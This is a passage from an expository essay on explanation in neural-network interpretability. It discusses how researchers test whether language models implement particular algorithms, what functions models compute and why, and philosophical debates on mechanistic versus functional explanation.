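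Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored perfectly on the networks trained to use it, and the second scored about 75 percent. On the other networks, the second algorithm scored perfectly and the first scored about 65 percent. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored perfectly or nearly so on both kinds of network, so only the scores from linear maps distinguished the algorithm a network was using from the other one.

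There is also reason to expect linear maps to work, because a neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. The next layer can therefore immediately use a variable that lies along a direction, but would need extra steps to decode one encoded by a complicated function. A linear map is also much less able to do the computation itself. In the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. However, the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have been doing part of the computation.

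The restriction to linear maps would be a mistake for a network that stores its variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, so several symbols could share one line, and no linear map can separate them. But Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which anyone has found a causal variable stored non-linearly. The circles on which networks place numbers are not an exception, because a linear map can pick out the plane that contains a circle.

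This leaves a dilemma. If a linear search fails, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may use it but represent its variables nonlinearly. A more powerful map might find such variables, but it might also succeed with an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues, who named their paper after this dilemma, see no principled way to decide how powerful the map should be and recommend judging case by case.

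Requiring the map to be linear therefore protects well against alignments that the map itself creates, but it does not help rule out the rival explanations of the XOR network, which arose without any change of coordinates.

### Accepting that every algorithm is there

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept the theorem. They take it to show that, for any suitable algorithm, we can control the network through some set of operations that makes it behave as if we had changed the algorithm's variables. In their view, this is enough for the network to implement the algorithm, but a true claim that a network implements an algorithm need not explain very much.

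They illustrate this with another circuit for comparing two pairs. Gate *D*₁ checks whether the first pair is identical, *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *D*₂. No gate checks whether the second pair is identical. But it is identical exactly when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal, so we can calculate *B*₂ from them and redescribe the circuit as the three-gate one.

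The difference appears when we intervene. In the three-gate circuit, we can set *B*₁ to 0 by changing one value. To get the same effect here, we have to fix *D*₁ at 0 and rewire *D*₂ so that it outputs 1 whenever the last two inputs differ. This gives us complete control, but many people would deny that the circuit was running the three-gate algorithm before we rewired it. Geiger and colleagues share some of this intuition, but they think it is about which explanations are good, not what the circuit implements.

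They answer Putnam and Searle by conceding that "this system implements that algorithm" can be a weak claim. This also makes the XOR results less alarming, since several algorithms can all be true of one network. But someone who wants to know how a language model picks "Mary" still has to ask which of the many algorithms it implements is the explanation. The control may also be only theoretical, as it was for the algorithm that no map could fit.

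### Testing on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues judge an explanation mostly by how well it predicts what the system will do in new cases. Suppose a child correctly compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces, and we explain this with the three-gate algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to correctly compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows. If the child fails, "same" was the wrong description of what the child was computing.

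Sutter and colleagues tried something similar with the sentences about names. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the sentences used to find the map. When they used one set of names to find the map and a different set to test it, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one scored reasonably well. The earlier success with untrained models had apparently depended on reusing the same names.

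Testing on new inputs of the same kind can expose a map that has memorised its examples, but researchers also need to restrict the maps to tell two general algorithms apart. In the task with two pairs, the objects were random numbers, so almost every test input was new, and the untrained network still scored over 80 percent. In the task with three pairs, non-linear maps gave the wrong algorithm high scores on new inputs too.

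Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used a harder and more useful test. They asked whether knowing a model's algorithm helps predict when the model will be right on unfamiliar kinds of input. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and used distributed alignment search, with linear maps, to find the variables of algorithms that earlier researchers had proposed.

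For sentences about two people, the variable is whether the correct name comes first or second. To predict whether the model would complete an unfamiliar sentence correctly, Huang and colleagues copied the variable's activations from that sentence into several ordinary sentences that the model had completed correctly. They predicted a correct answer if the model's answers to the ordinary sentences changed as the algorithm requires. Otherwise, they predicted a mistake, because the model had probably failed to compute the variable.

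They compared this with methods that ignore the algorithm, such as using the model's own confidence or training a classifier on its activations. In the scores below, 1 means a method ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | What changed | Best method that ignores the algorithm | Patching the algorithm's variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people receives something | Names from another language | 0.767 | 0.997 |
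| Whether a price is within a range | Currency format | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Recalling facts | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions | An added distraction | 0.770 | 0.810 |

Patching the variable was the best method in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings, and its average score was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods. It did less well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where researchers know little about the algorithm. It scored 0.785 there, slightly below the model's confidence at 0.810. Huang and colleagues point out that these questions range from international law to abstract algebra and share little except their format.

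This is good evidence that the variables are part of how the model gets its answers, and that they keep the same role outside the sentences researchers used to find them. Better accuracy under patching generally went with better predictions, but some places in the network with almost perfect accuracy predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes the variable in those places whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest that when two places seem to hold the same variable and score equally well under patching, researchers should prefer the one that predicts better.

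They did not test rival algorithms against each other, so we can't tell from their results how often prediction could decide between two that both pass the patching tests. Prediction could hardly do so for the XOR network, which has only four possible inputs apart from noise. Geiger and colleagues would also like explanations to predict how a system will behave after further training, and two algorithms that fit a network equally well now might lead to different predictions about its later behavior.

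## What a network computes, and why that function

Researchers who test whether a network runs a particular algorithm usually know what function it computes, because they chose the task. But developers train a language model only to predict text, and most of what it does, such as making verbs agree or adding numbers, it learns along the way without anyone having chosen it. Researchers then have to work out which functions the model computes. An explanation at Marr's computational level must also say why it computes those functions and not others, and philosophers disagree about what an answer should contain.

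### Readings of the computational level

Bechtel and Shagrir sort through the ways in which people have interpreted Marr's top level. Each interpretation gives a different account of the invented model that continues "The keys on the table" with "are":

- The computational level states the phenomenon, which is that the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The two lower levels do all the explaining.
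- It gives a mechanism sketch, "find the subject, check its number, choose the verb", and researchers will fill in the heads and neurons later.
- It describes an idealised competence, that of a model that always makes verbs agree. The lower levels explain why the real model writes "are" after "The key to the cabinets in the offices near the stations".
- It specifies a mathematical function, here one from sentences to verb forms. The philosopher Frances Egan holds this view and thinks that such a formal theory is already explanatory.
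- It specifies the function and shows why that function suits the system's environment. This is Bechtel and Shagrir's own reading, and it requires studying English as well as the model.

The choice of reading affects how much work circuit researchers have left at the computational level. If that level only has to state the phenomenon, it is already complete when their research begins. The computational claim that He and colleagues give as an example, that a model can complete sentences grammatically, only states the phenomenon. A mathematical function is more informative because it also covers untested sentences, but we could know the function without knowing why the model computes it. Bechtel and Shagrir's reading, which also requires that reason, is the most demanding and the closest to what Marr wrote.

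### Why one brain circuit integrates

Their example of what the "why" adds is the neural integrator, the brainstem network that turns eye-velocity signals into eye-position signals. Whenever the eyes jump between targets, follow moving objects or turn to compensate for head movements, a velocity signal goes straight to the motor neurons that control the eye muscles. Those neurons also need a position signal, which the integrator supplies.

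Suppose the eye starts out pointing straight ahead, then turns right at 100 degrees per second for 20 milliseconds, at 300 for another 20, and at 100 for a final 20. It has turned 2 + 6 + 2 = 10 degrees. If the network adds up the velocity signals over time in the same way, its output will stand for 10 degrees to the right, which is where the eye is. If the network multiplied the velocities, its output wouldn't correspond to any position of the eye.

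Velocity and position are related in the same way in the eye and in the brain. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that this match explains why integration is the right function for the brain to compute. They find a similar match in Marr's theory of edge detection, in which early vision detects places where the second derivative of brightness crosses zero. Brightness changes most sharply at these places, which often lie along the edges of physical objects.

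The match also helped scientists discover the function. Recordings had shown velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and scientists who knew how velocity relates to position quickly inferred the step in between. Bechtel and Shagrir concede that Marr was too optimistic about finding such clues, because the relevant facts about the environment often aren't obvious. A language model's environment is text, and nobody has a theory of text as simple as the relation between velocity and position.

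### What a language model computes

It is roughly true that a language model trained only on text computes the probability of each possible next word, but this description is too general to explain much. It applies equally to the agreement circuit, the 28 neurons that Llama uses for addition and everything else in the model. It explains about as little as saying that the neural integrator helps to keep the animal alive.

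More specific functions can have a "why" of the kind Bechtel and Shagrir want. An English verb agrees with its subject, which may be several words away. A model that preserves this relation will predict verbs better than one that uses the nearest noun, which in "The keys on the table" is the singular "table" rather than the plural subject "keys". This explanation comes from facts about English and about training.

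Modern networks learn from text, computer code and mathematics, all of which come from systems of symbols and rules. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) conclude that these systems belong at the computational level because they describe the problem the networks have to solve. The networks may not use symbols or rules internally, since they may approximate a grammar very closely by other means. Griffiths and colleagues offer this distinction as a way to settle the old dispute over whether a network that lacks symbols can explain thought.

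The objective that training rewards, the function that the trained network computes, and the user's goal are different things, though people often confuse them. Nanda and colleagues' network shows that the objective doesn't determine the function. Training rewarded correct answers to the same set of sums throughout, but the network only memorised those sums at first and didn't compute addition until much later. Someone who asks a chatbot to decode a message wants it decoded, whatever function the chatbot learned to compute. Showing that anything inside the model counts as a goal would take separate evidence.

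Later training also changes the objective. Developers tune chatbots to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer, and they train reasoning models to solve problems. After this training, the probabilities a model produces are no longer estimates of how a document on the internet would continue.

### Deriving mistakes from the training task

Although next-word prediction is such a general task, it has led to some successful predictions about how language models behave. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned about language models as biologists reason about animals, from the problems they have to solve. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. Language models have to predict the next word of internet text with the resources of a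 neural network, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that they would favour probable text even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

One of their eleven tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Each message has exactly one correct decoding. But a network's decoding is unlikely to be perfect, so it will usually give several candidates some chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate is proportional to

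P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the candidate fits the coded letters, and the second is how common such text is in general. Suppose the right word fits the coded letters 3 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong word is 10 times as common. The wrong word then wins by 10 to 3. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, once decoded the strange name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues place their claim at Marr's computational level. It is about the problem the model has to solve, and they don't claim that the model calculates these two factors.

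GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of shift cipher messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but 13 percent when the answer was a jumble of unlikely words. Its accuracy also depended on the size of the shift, although every shift requires the same procedure. On ordinary sentences, it scored 82 percent with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but below 3 percent with any shift other than 1, 3 or 13. Those three shifts are the most common on the internet. People use 1 to explain the cipher, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

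The difficulty of the task can't explain these results, since a shift of 2 should be about as hard as a shift of 1 or 3. Similarly, GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 percent accuracy, but into reverse order, which is mentioned far less often in text, with 32 percent. For numbers, where both orders are mentioned about equally often, it scored 82 and 80 percent. It's unclear why GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which is by far the most common shift in the sample of web text that McCoy and colleagues checked. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from their sample.

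Their theory predicts which cases will be harder, but not how much harder, and it doesn't identify the parts of the network responsible. They also left instruction tuning out of the analysis, on the grounds that next-word prediction takes up much more of the training.

That omission matters more for reasoning models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable. The task's frequency mattered much less than in the earlier tests. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters, a rare task, with 99.9 percent, although it generated far more text to work out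 the rare task. Earlier in 2024, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* had found that ordinary models also decode ciphers better when asked to write out their steps, but still imperfectly.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete account must consider every kind of optimisation a system has gone through. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If o1 is sensitive to probability, we can attribute that to next-word prediction, and if it isn't, we can attribute that to the training in reasoning. To rule anything out, someone would have to say in advance how much each kind of training should matter. It might help to measure a model's initial preferences directly. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) does this by asking models to guess the shift used in a cipher from texts that give no meaningful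 evidence for any particular shift.

### Deriving the shape of the activations

A theory of the task can also predict what is inside a network, if we know exactly what produced the training data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One example process emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats.

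Someone who sees only the digits can't be sure where in the cycle the process is. The best strategy is to keep a probability for each position, which Shai and colleagues call a belief state. After each digit, the observer multiplies the probability of each position by the chance that it would emit that digit, moves every position on by one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Some belief states look like this:

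| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is probably 1 following "1, 0" and certainly 0 following "0, 1". A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit would therefore do worse one step later. So keeping track of more than that prediction is useful, even though training rewards only next-digit prediction.

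Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the possible belief states form a fractal. They calculated the correct belief state for each input and used linear regression to predict it from the network's activations. This recovered the fractal, which lay on a plane in the 64-dimensional activation space. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the regression also worked on inputs they hadn't used to fit it. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the predicted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

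Another process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-bit predictions, R² was only 0.31.

These results are impressive because the theory came first, and probably nobody would have looked for a fractal without it. But the processes had at most five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network has a circuit that updates the beliefs. The theory also doesn't explain why the representation is linear. A transformer built by hand handles the process with two random bits perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Optimal prediction explains why the information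 is useful, but the form it takes must depend at least partly on training.

Later studies moved closer to real language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them invented for the study. The models had to work out each process from the sequence alone. At the best layer, linear regression recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced one belief state with another, the model's predictions shifted to match the new one, but a random belief state did not have this effect.

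This is a broader test than the original, but Balcells and colleagues had selected processes that the models could predict well. The prediction for the next letter is also a linear function of the belief state, so the interventions may have worked only by changing that prediction. Balcells and colleagues showed that they could alter the rest of the belief state separately, but not that the rest affects any later prediction. The models also seem to use the information imperfectly. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions, for instance, were typically about as accurate as predictions based on just the last three to five letters.

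Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing. Jerpelea steered a language model at each step of its writing along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The steering usually stayed on the same direction and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one on a ring. A small model trained on 400,000 of the resulting documents represented the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. Another model, trained on text in which the steering jumped to any of the other seven directions, scored 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the 0.49 comes from recognising a direction by its effect on the text, and only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the model learned how the directions follow one another. The difference disappeared in the part of each document before the first move, where knowing about the ring does not help.

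The evidence that networks track hidden variables is weaker for ordinary English than for data that researchers generated from known hidden variables. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large language models for groups of features with the geometry expected of beliefs about hidden variables. Prediction and intervention both supported that interpretation for only one group.

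### Memorising or generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* why training leads a network to compute one function rather than another that would also work. They studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights.

In one experiment, a transformer had to predict the next ball in a sequence drawn from an urn. Suppose there are two colours and the network has trained on two urns, one with 90 percent red balls and one with 10 percent. Its input is now a sequence of 6 red balls and 4 blue ones. A memorising predictor considers only the two training urns. The mostly red urn is 81 times as likely to have produced this sequence, so the predictor gives red a probability of 0.89. A generalising predictor allows for any mixture of colours and estimates (6 + 1)/(10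 + 2) = 0.58. The memorising predictor is more accurate than the generalising one on urns from training, but less accurate on new urns.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on this task, on linear regression and on classification. With few training tasks, the networks behaved like the memoriser, and with many, like the generaliser. In between, they generalised at first and memorised later. This was puzzling, because memorising almost always gives lower error on the training tasks. The explanation treats the network as a rational learner that weighs accuracy against simplicity:

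log odds of memorising = γ × *N*^(1 − α) × Δ*L* − log 2 × (*M*^β − *G*^β)

*N* is the number of training steps, and Δ*L* is the memoriser's advantage in accuracy on the training tasks. *M* and *G* are the lengths of the shortest programs for the memoriser and the generaliser, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing code and data. Early in training, *N* is small and the generaliser prevails because it is simpler. As *N* grows, accuracy matters more and the memoriser replaces it. Each additional urn makes the memoriser's program longer, which delays the switch.

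They fitted only α, β and γ, using the networks' predictions in some of the training conditions, and then predicted the rest without looking at the weights. The formula predicted the networks' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, and did about as well on the other two tasks by other measures. It also implied that doubling the number of tasks should more than double the time before memorising takes over. This was right, except that the last two switches they observed came later than predicted.

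The formula describes competition between two functions that the researchers chose in advance, and it has been tested only on the kinds of sequence the networks trained on. It also doesn't obviously carry over to other tasks. Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, memorised before it generalised, even though its general method looks simpler than a list of thousands of answers.

### Training as the explanation

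These theories all assume that training will find a good solution. Some philosophers think a hard enough task will also narrow down how a network solves it. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task probably do so in similar ways. They call this the contravariance principle. If it holds, we could infer a good deal about how a network works internally from its task.

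The linguist Philip Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language. He argues that language is hard partly because it breaks down into very different problems, and that systems can reach the same end by different means. For example, sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply that people don't process sounds, grammar and meaning as separately as Resnik's argument suggests. They add that dolphin researchers would still learn a lot about catching prey from a shark they could study.

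Evidence for the principle from small networks is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found fewer possible explanations for networks that learned several logic gates at once, as the principle predicts, but many remained. The Clock and Pizza algorithms are a weak counterexample, since modular addition is an easy task.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a mathematical theory of the training process, which they call learning mechanics. Mathematicians can already describe exactly how some simplified networks train. Other networks are easier to analyse when theorists treat them as infinitely wide, and simple laws predict how error falls as models grow. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics, and hope each will support the other.

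Such a theory might explain why training produces certain kinds of circuit, which would give circuit research a firmer foundation. But it is mostly about averages and other coarse statistics, and Simon and colleagues say it shouldn't try to describe everything. It probably couldn't explain an agreement circuit without facts about English.

An explanation based on training can also differ from Marr's "why". If GPT-2's backup heads are a by-product of dropout, as Wang and colleagues suspect, a theory of why completing sentences requires them would be mistaken. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this risk, citing Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticised fellow biologists for assuming that every trait is an adaptation.

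### Functions with no short description

Some people doubt that what a network computes can be described simply. In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton argued that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved that problem long ago. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote in 2025 that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald think this is too pessimistic about language, where linguists already have concise theories that help predict what models do.

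The two sides may be talking about different functions. Strictly speaking, the invented agreement model computes whether the plural nouns receive more than half of the copying head's attention. This usually gives the same answer as the agreement rule, and calling the function "agreement" is shorter because it leaves out the model's mistakes. The exact function of a real model would be far more complicated.

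Bechtel and Shagrir see a similar difference between Marr and researchers who model the mind with Bayesian statistics. Marr wanted to know the function that a system computes, even if he idealised it, while the Bayesians describe the function that it should compute and assume that the real system comes close. To explain why a language model computes what it does, it is usually better to start with the function it should compute, because there is a good reason for verbs to agree and no good reason for the mistakes. But then researchers also have to report how close the model comes and where it fails. For example, GPT-4 comes close to decoding shift ciphers only for three shifts, and mostly for ordinary sentences.

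### Accounts fitted after the fact

Researchers can easily make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing their assumptions after seeing it. Some researchers had called the generalising predictor non-Bayesian, because the memoriser is optimal for the tasks the network trained on. Wurgaft and colleagues make the generalising predictor optimal by adding a preference for simplicity. They acknowledge, as a critic would, that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions.

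Their best defence is that they fixed three numbers and then predicted the behaviour of networks they hadn't fitted, and that the formula did not work well without its assumptions about learning. Shai and colleagues had even less freedom, because the hidden process determined the fractal before they looked at any activations. McCoy and colleagues had more freedom, since they predicted only that accuracy would be higher in one condition than in another. But they made that prediction for many tasks, and a shift of 2 could well have been as easy as a shift of 3.

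### Commitments hidden in the choice of model

Even a theory that seems to be only about a function can depend on choices at the lower levels. In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of surprisal theory, a popular theory of reading which holds that a word takes more effort the less predictable it is. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given its context, so in base 2 a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Supporters say the theory is neutral about how readers represent a sentence, because its formula includes only the word and its context.

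Researchers normally get the probabilities from a language model, though, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that no model is neutral. They compared GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa on over 3,000 unfinished sentences that people had completed. The three models arrived at their predictions in very different ways. RoBERTa's top predictions turned into word fragments and punctuation in its middle layers, while Pythia's began as fragments and became words.

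This evidence doesn't damage the theory much. A claim at the computational level is supposed to allow for different algorithms, and the final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92. The criticism is stronger where the choice of model changes the function being computed. RoBERTa learned to fill in gaps from the words on both sides, which is a different task from predicting the next word. Language models also nearly always predict pieces of words, while the theory is about whole words. And when researchers try dozens or hundreds of models to see which best fits reading times, a good fit doesn't explain why readers should be sensitive to predictability.

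A good fit can be weak evidence for an explanation. Surprisal fitted a widely used set of reading times well even though the original release listed the times one word out of place. Researchers who thought they were predicting the effort of reading one word were predicting the effort of reading its neighbour.

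## Whether a higher-level explanation can stand without the mechanism

Surprisal theory is supposed to hold however readers work out a word's probability. Philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether a theory like this can explain anything by itself. The argument matters for neural networks because a mechanism can change while the higher-level description still seems true. Suppose developers train the invented agreement model further, using only short sentences, and the copying head starts attending to the nearest noun instead of the subject. The description "find the subject, check its number, choose the verb" is now false, but it still fits every test sentence that has only one noun. Nobody will notice the error until the model gets a sentence like "The key to the cabinets...", where the nearest noun isn't the subject.

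### Capacities made of simpler capacities

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins (1975) holds that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins observed that nearly all philosophers had instead taken functions to explain why a thing is present, as when people say that animals have hearts in order to pump blood. On Cummins's account, we explain a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how they combine. The three-step procedure for agreement is an analysis of this kind, and it doesn't mention attention heads or neurons.

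Jerry Fodor concluded that psychology is autonomous, meaning that its theories don't depend on neuroscience. *The cognitive neuroscience revolution* (Boone and Piccinini, 2015) quotes several philosophers with similar views, including Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that "We could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter." Boone and Piccinini trace the idea to digital computers. One computer can run many programs, so someone who wants to know how it plays chess can study the program and ignore the chip. That reasoning lets us ignore the chips that run a language model, but not its weights, because the model has no separate program to study instead.

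Cummins also wrote in 1983 that different ways of interpreting a system's inner workings as steps in a program are not competitors. Some mechanists complained that this makes it impossible to distinguish how a system works from how it might work. Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, considers the complaint unfair, because Cummins required the steps to match the causes that lead from input to output. By that standard, the three-step analysis of the agreement model became false when the head switched to the nearest noun. But Cummins also held that a functional analysis puts only "very indirect constraints" on the parts, so someone using this method has little reason to check the head.

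### Sketches of mechanisms

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a functional analysis is an incomplete mechanistic explanation. According to Piccinini's summary, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, the analysis leaves out some structural aspects of a mechanism, and adding them makes it a full explanation. On this view, if an analysis of how a model chooses verbs includes the step "find the subject", that step stands for whatever part of the model finds the subject. If no part does, the analysis is a false sketch, even if it predicts the model's verbs well.

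A reader who commented on Piccinini's summary thought this view undervalues good functional analyses, such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's account of how people solve cryptarithmetic puzzles, in which letters stand for the digits of a sum. According to the commenter, the account predicts people's steps with about 90 percent accuracy and can be adapted to individual differences, which would be a striking accident if it explained nothing. The commenter granted that it explains only the stages of the task, their order and the result. That is still a lot, and an algorithmic account of a language model offers roughly the same kind of explanation.

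*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver make a claim about what functional analyses are, but support it with reasons about what they should be. Psychologists might do better to connect their analyses to mechanisms, but it doesn't follow that the analyses already describe mechanisms. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the underlying disagreement may be about what makes something a task. If that doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs the task, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. Verb agreement seems to be such a task, since English grammar defines it.

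Daniel Weiskopf argues in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that some non-mechanistic models of cognition meet the standards for good explanations. One of his examples is Hummel and Biederman's model of object recognition, which contains links that work at infinite speed, a physical impossibility. Weiskopf thinks the modellers never clearly intended to replace these links, because the links help to isolate what synchronised firing contributes to recognition. Zednik replies that the links make the model easier to understand but obscure other causes. Such a model may get the broad pattern of behaviour right, but it is unlikely to predict exact reaction times, and researchers who want those will have to replace the links.

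If Zednik is right, a higher-level account that doesn't match the mechanism should fail first in the details. For language models, these details are mostly errors, such as which sums Qwen gets wrong. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* notes that it is still an open question how much psychological and neural models can differ in the causes they describe, and how scientists should resolve conflicts between them.

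### One computation, many mechanisms

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta raised a more serious problem for mechanists in 2014. According to *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation* (Wajnerman Paz, 2017), Chirimuuta claimed that we need non-mechanistic standards to judge models of canonical neural computations, which are standard operations that brains use in many places.

The main example is normalisation. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond strongly to a vertical bar, but much less if a horizontal bar crosses it, even though the input they receive from earlier in the visual pathway is the same. David Heeger proposed in 1992 that the activity of nearby cells divides each cell's response:

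response = *E* / (σ² + sum of *E* over the local cells)

Here *E* is how strongly the image drives a cell, and σ² is a constant. Suppose σ² is 10, there is one cell for each direction, and each bar drives the cell tuned to it with a strength of 10. The vertical bar alone gives the vertical cell a response of 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5. Adding the horizontal bar lowers the response to 10/(10 + 20) = 0.33.

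Normalisation also helps cells stay selective when contrast rises. Suppose a bright vertical bar drives the vertical cell with a strength of 100 and a cell tuned to a slight tilt with a strength of 20. If responses were capped at 20, both cells would respond equally. With normalisation, the responses are 100/130 = 0.77 and 20/130 = 0.15, so the vertical cell still responds five times as strongly.

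In 1994 Heeger and Matteo Carandini suggested a specific kind of inhibition as the mechanism, but in later experiments blocking inhibition didn't abolish the effect. The same equation also fitted responses in the retina, the auditory cortex and the olfactory systems of invertebrates, apparently with different mechanisms. Carandini and Heeger concluded in 2012 that these systems share a computation but not necessarily a mechanism. Chirimuuta argues that describing each mechanism in more detail obscures what they have in common.

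The other example, the Gabor model, describes the pattern of light and dark that a visual cell responds to as a ripple that fades away from its centre. Nothing in the equation corresponds to a part of the cell or its wiring. But a Gabor pattern minimises the combined uncertainty about where something is in an image and how fine its stripes are, which suggests why cells might use it. The explanation also lets us answer a what-if question. If the brain didn't need to know how fine the stripes were, we should expect cells to respond to a different pattern that is best for locating things.

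Explanations like these predict what will change if the task or the environment changes. They don't predict what will happen if the mechanism breaks, because normalisation, for example, would be just as useful to a brain that had lost the ability to do it.

### Leaving out details

Chirimuuta argued against David Kaplan's claim that, other things being equal, a more detailed and accurate model gives a better explanation. Many people who favour mechanistic explanation don't accept it either. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argued in 2013 that scientists often explain a mechanism by its organisation and deliberately ignore many properties of its parts. Boone and Piccinini agree, and they distinguish a mechanism sketch, which omits details that nobody knows yet, from a mechanism schema, which omits details on purpose.

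Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 model of the nerve impulse explains the changing voltage by changes in how easily charged particles cross the cell's membrane. At the time, nobody knew how the membrane did this. Biologists later discovered the channels responsible, and the model went from a sketch, which has gaps nobody can yet fill, to a schema, which leaves out known details. Its equations stayed the same. The model remained useful without describing the channels, partly because it applies to many kinds of neuron whose details differ.

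Normalisation fits this reply fairly well, because the equation can be read as a very abstract description of cells that suppress their neighbours. Wajnerman Paz also argues that the usual interpretation of canonical computations is mechanistic. The efficiency argument for Gabor patterns is harder to answer this way. Boone and Piccinini accept that some analyses concern only the efficiency of a neural code, and set them aside as a different kind of explanation from the one they are discussing. They seem to concede Chirimuuta's point about "why" questions while keeping the mechanists' claim about "how" questions.

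The difference between a sketch and a schema also affects whether we get warning of failure. Pufferfish poison blocks the channels that let sodium into a nerve cell, but predicting that it will stop the impulse requires knowing about the channels as well as the 1952 equations. Similarly, researchers who have traced the three steps of agreement to particular heads can test those heads again whenever developers retrain the model, while researchers who know only the steps can test only the model's answers.

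### An abstract model that runs

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, keep Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, but they change what counts as corresponding. They add two conditions:

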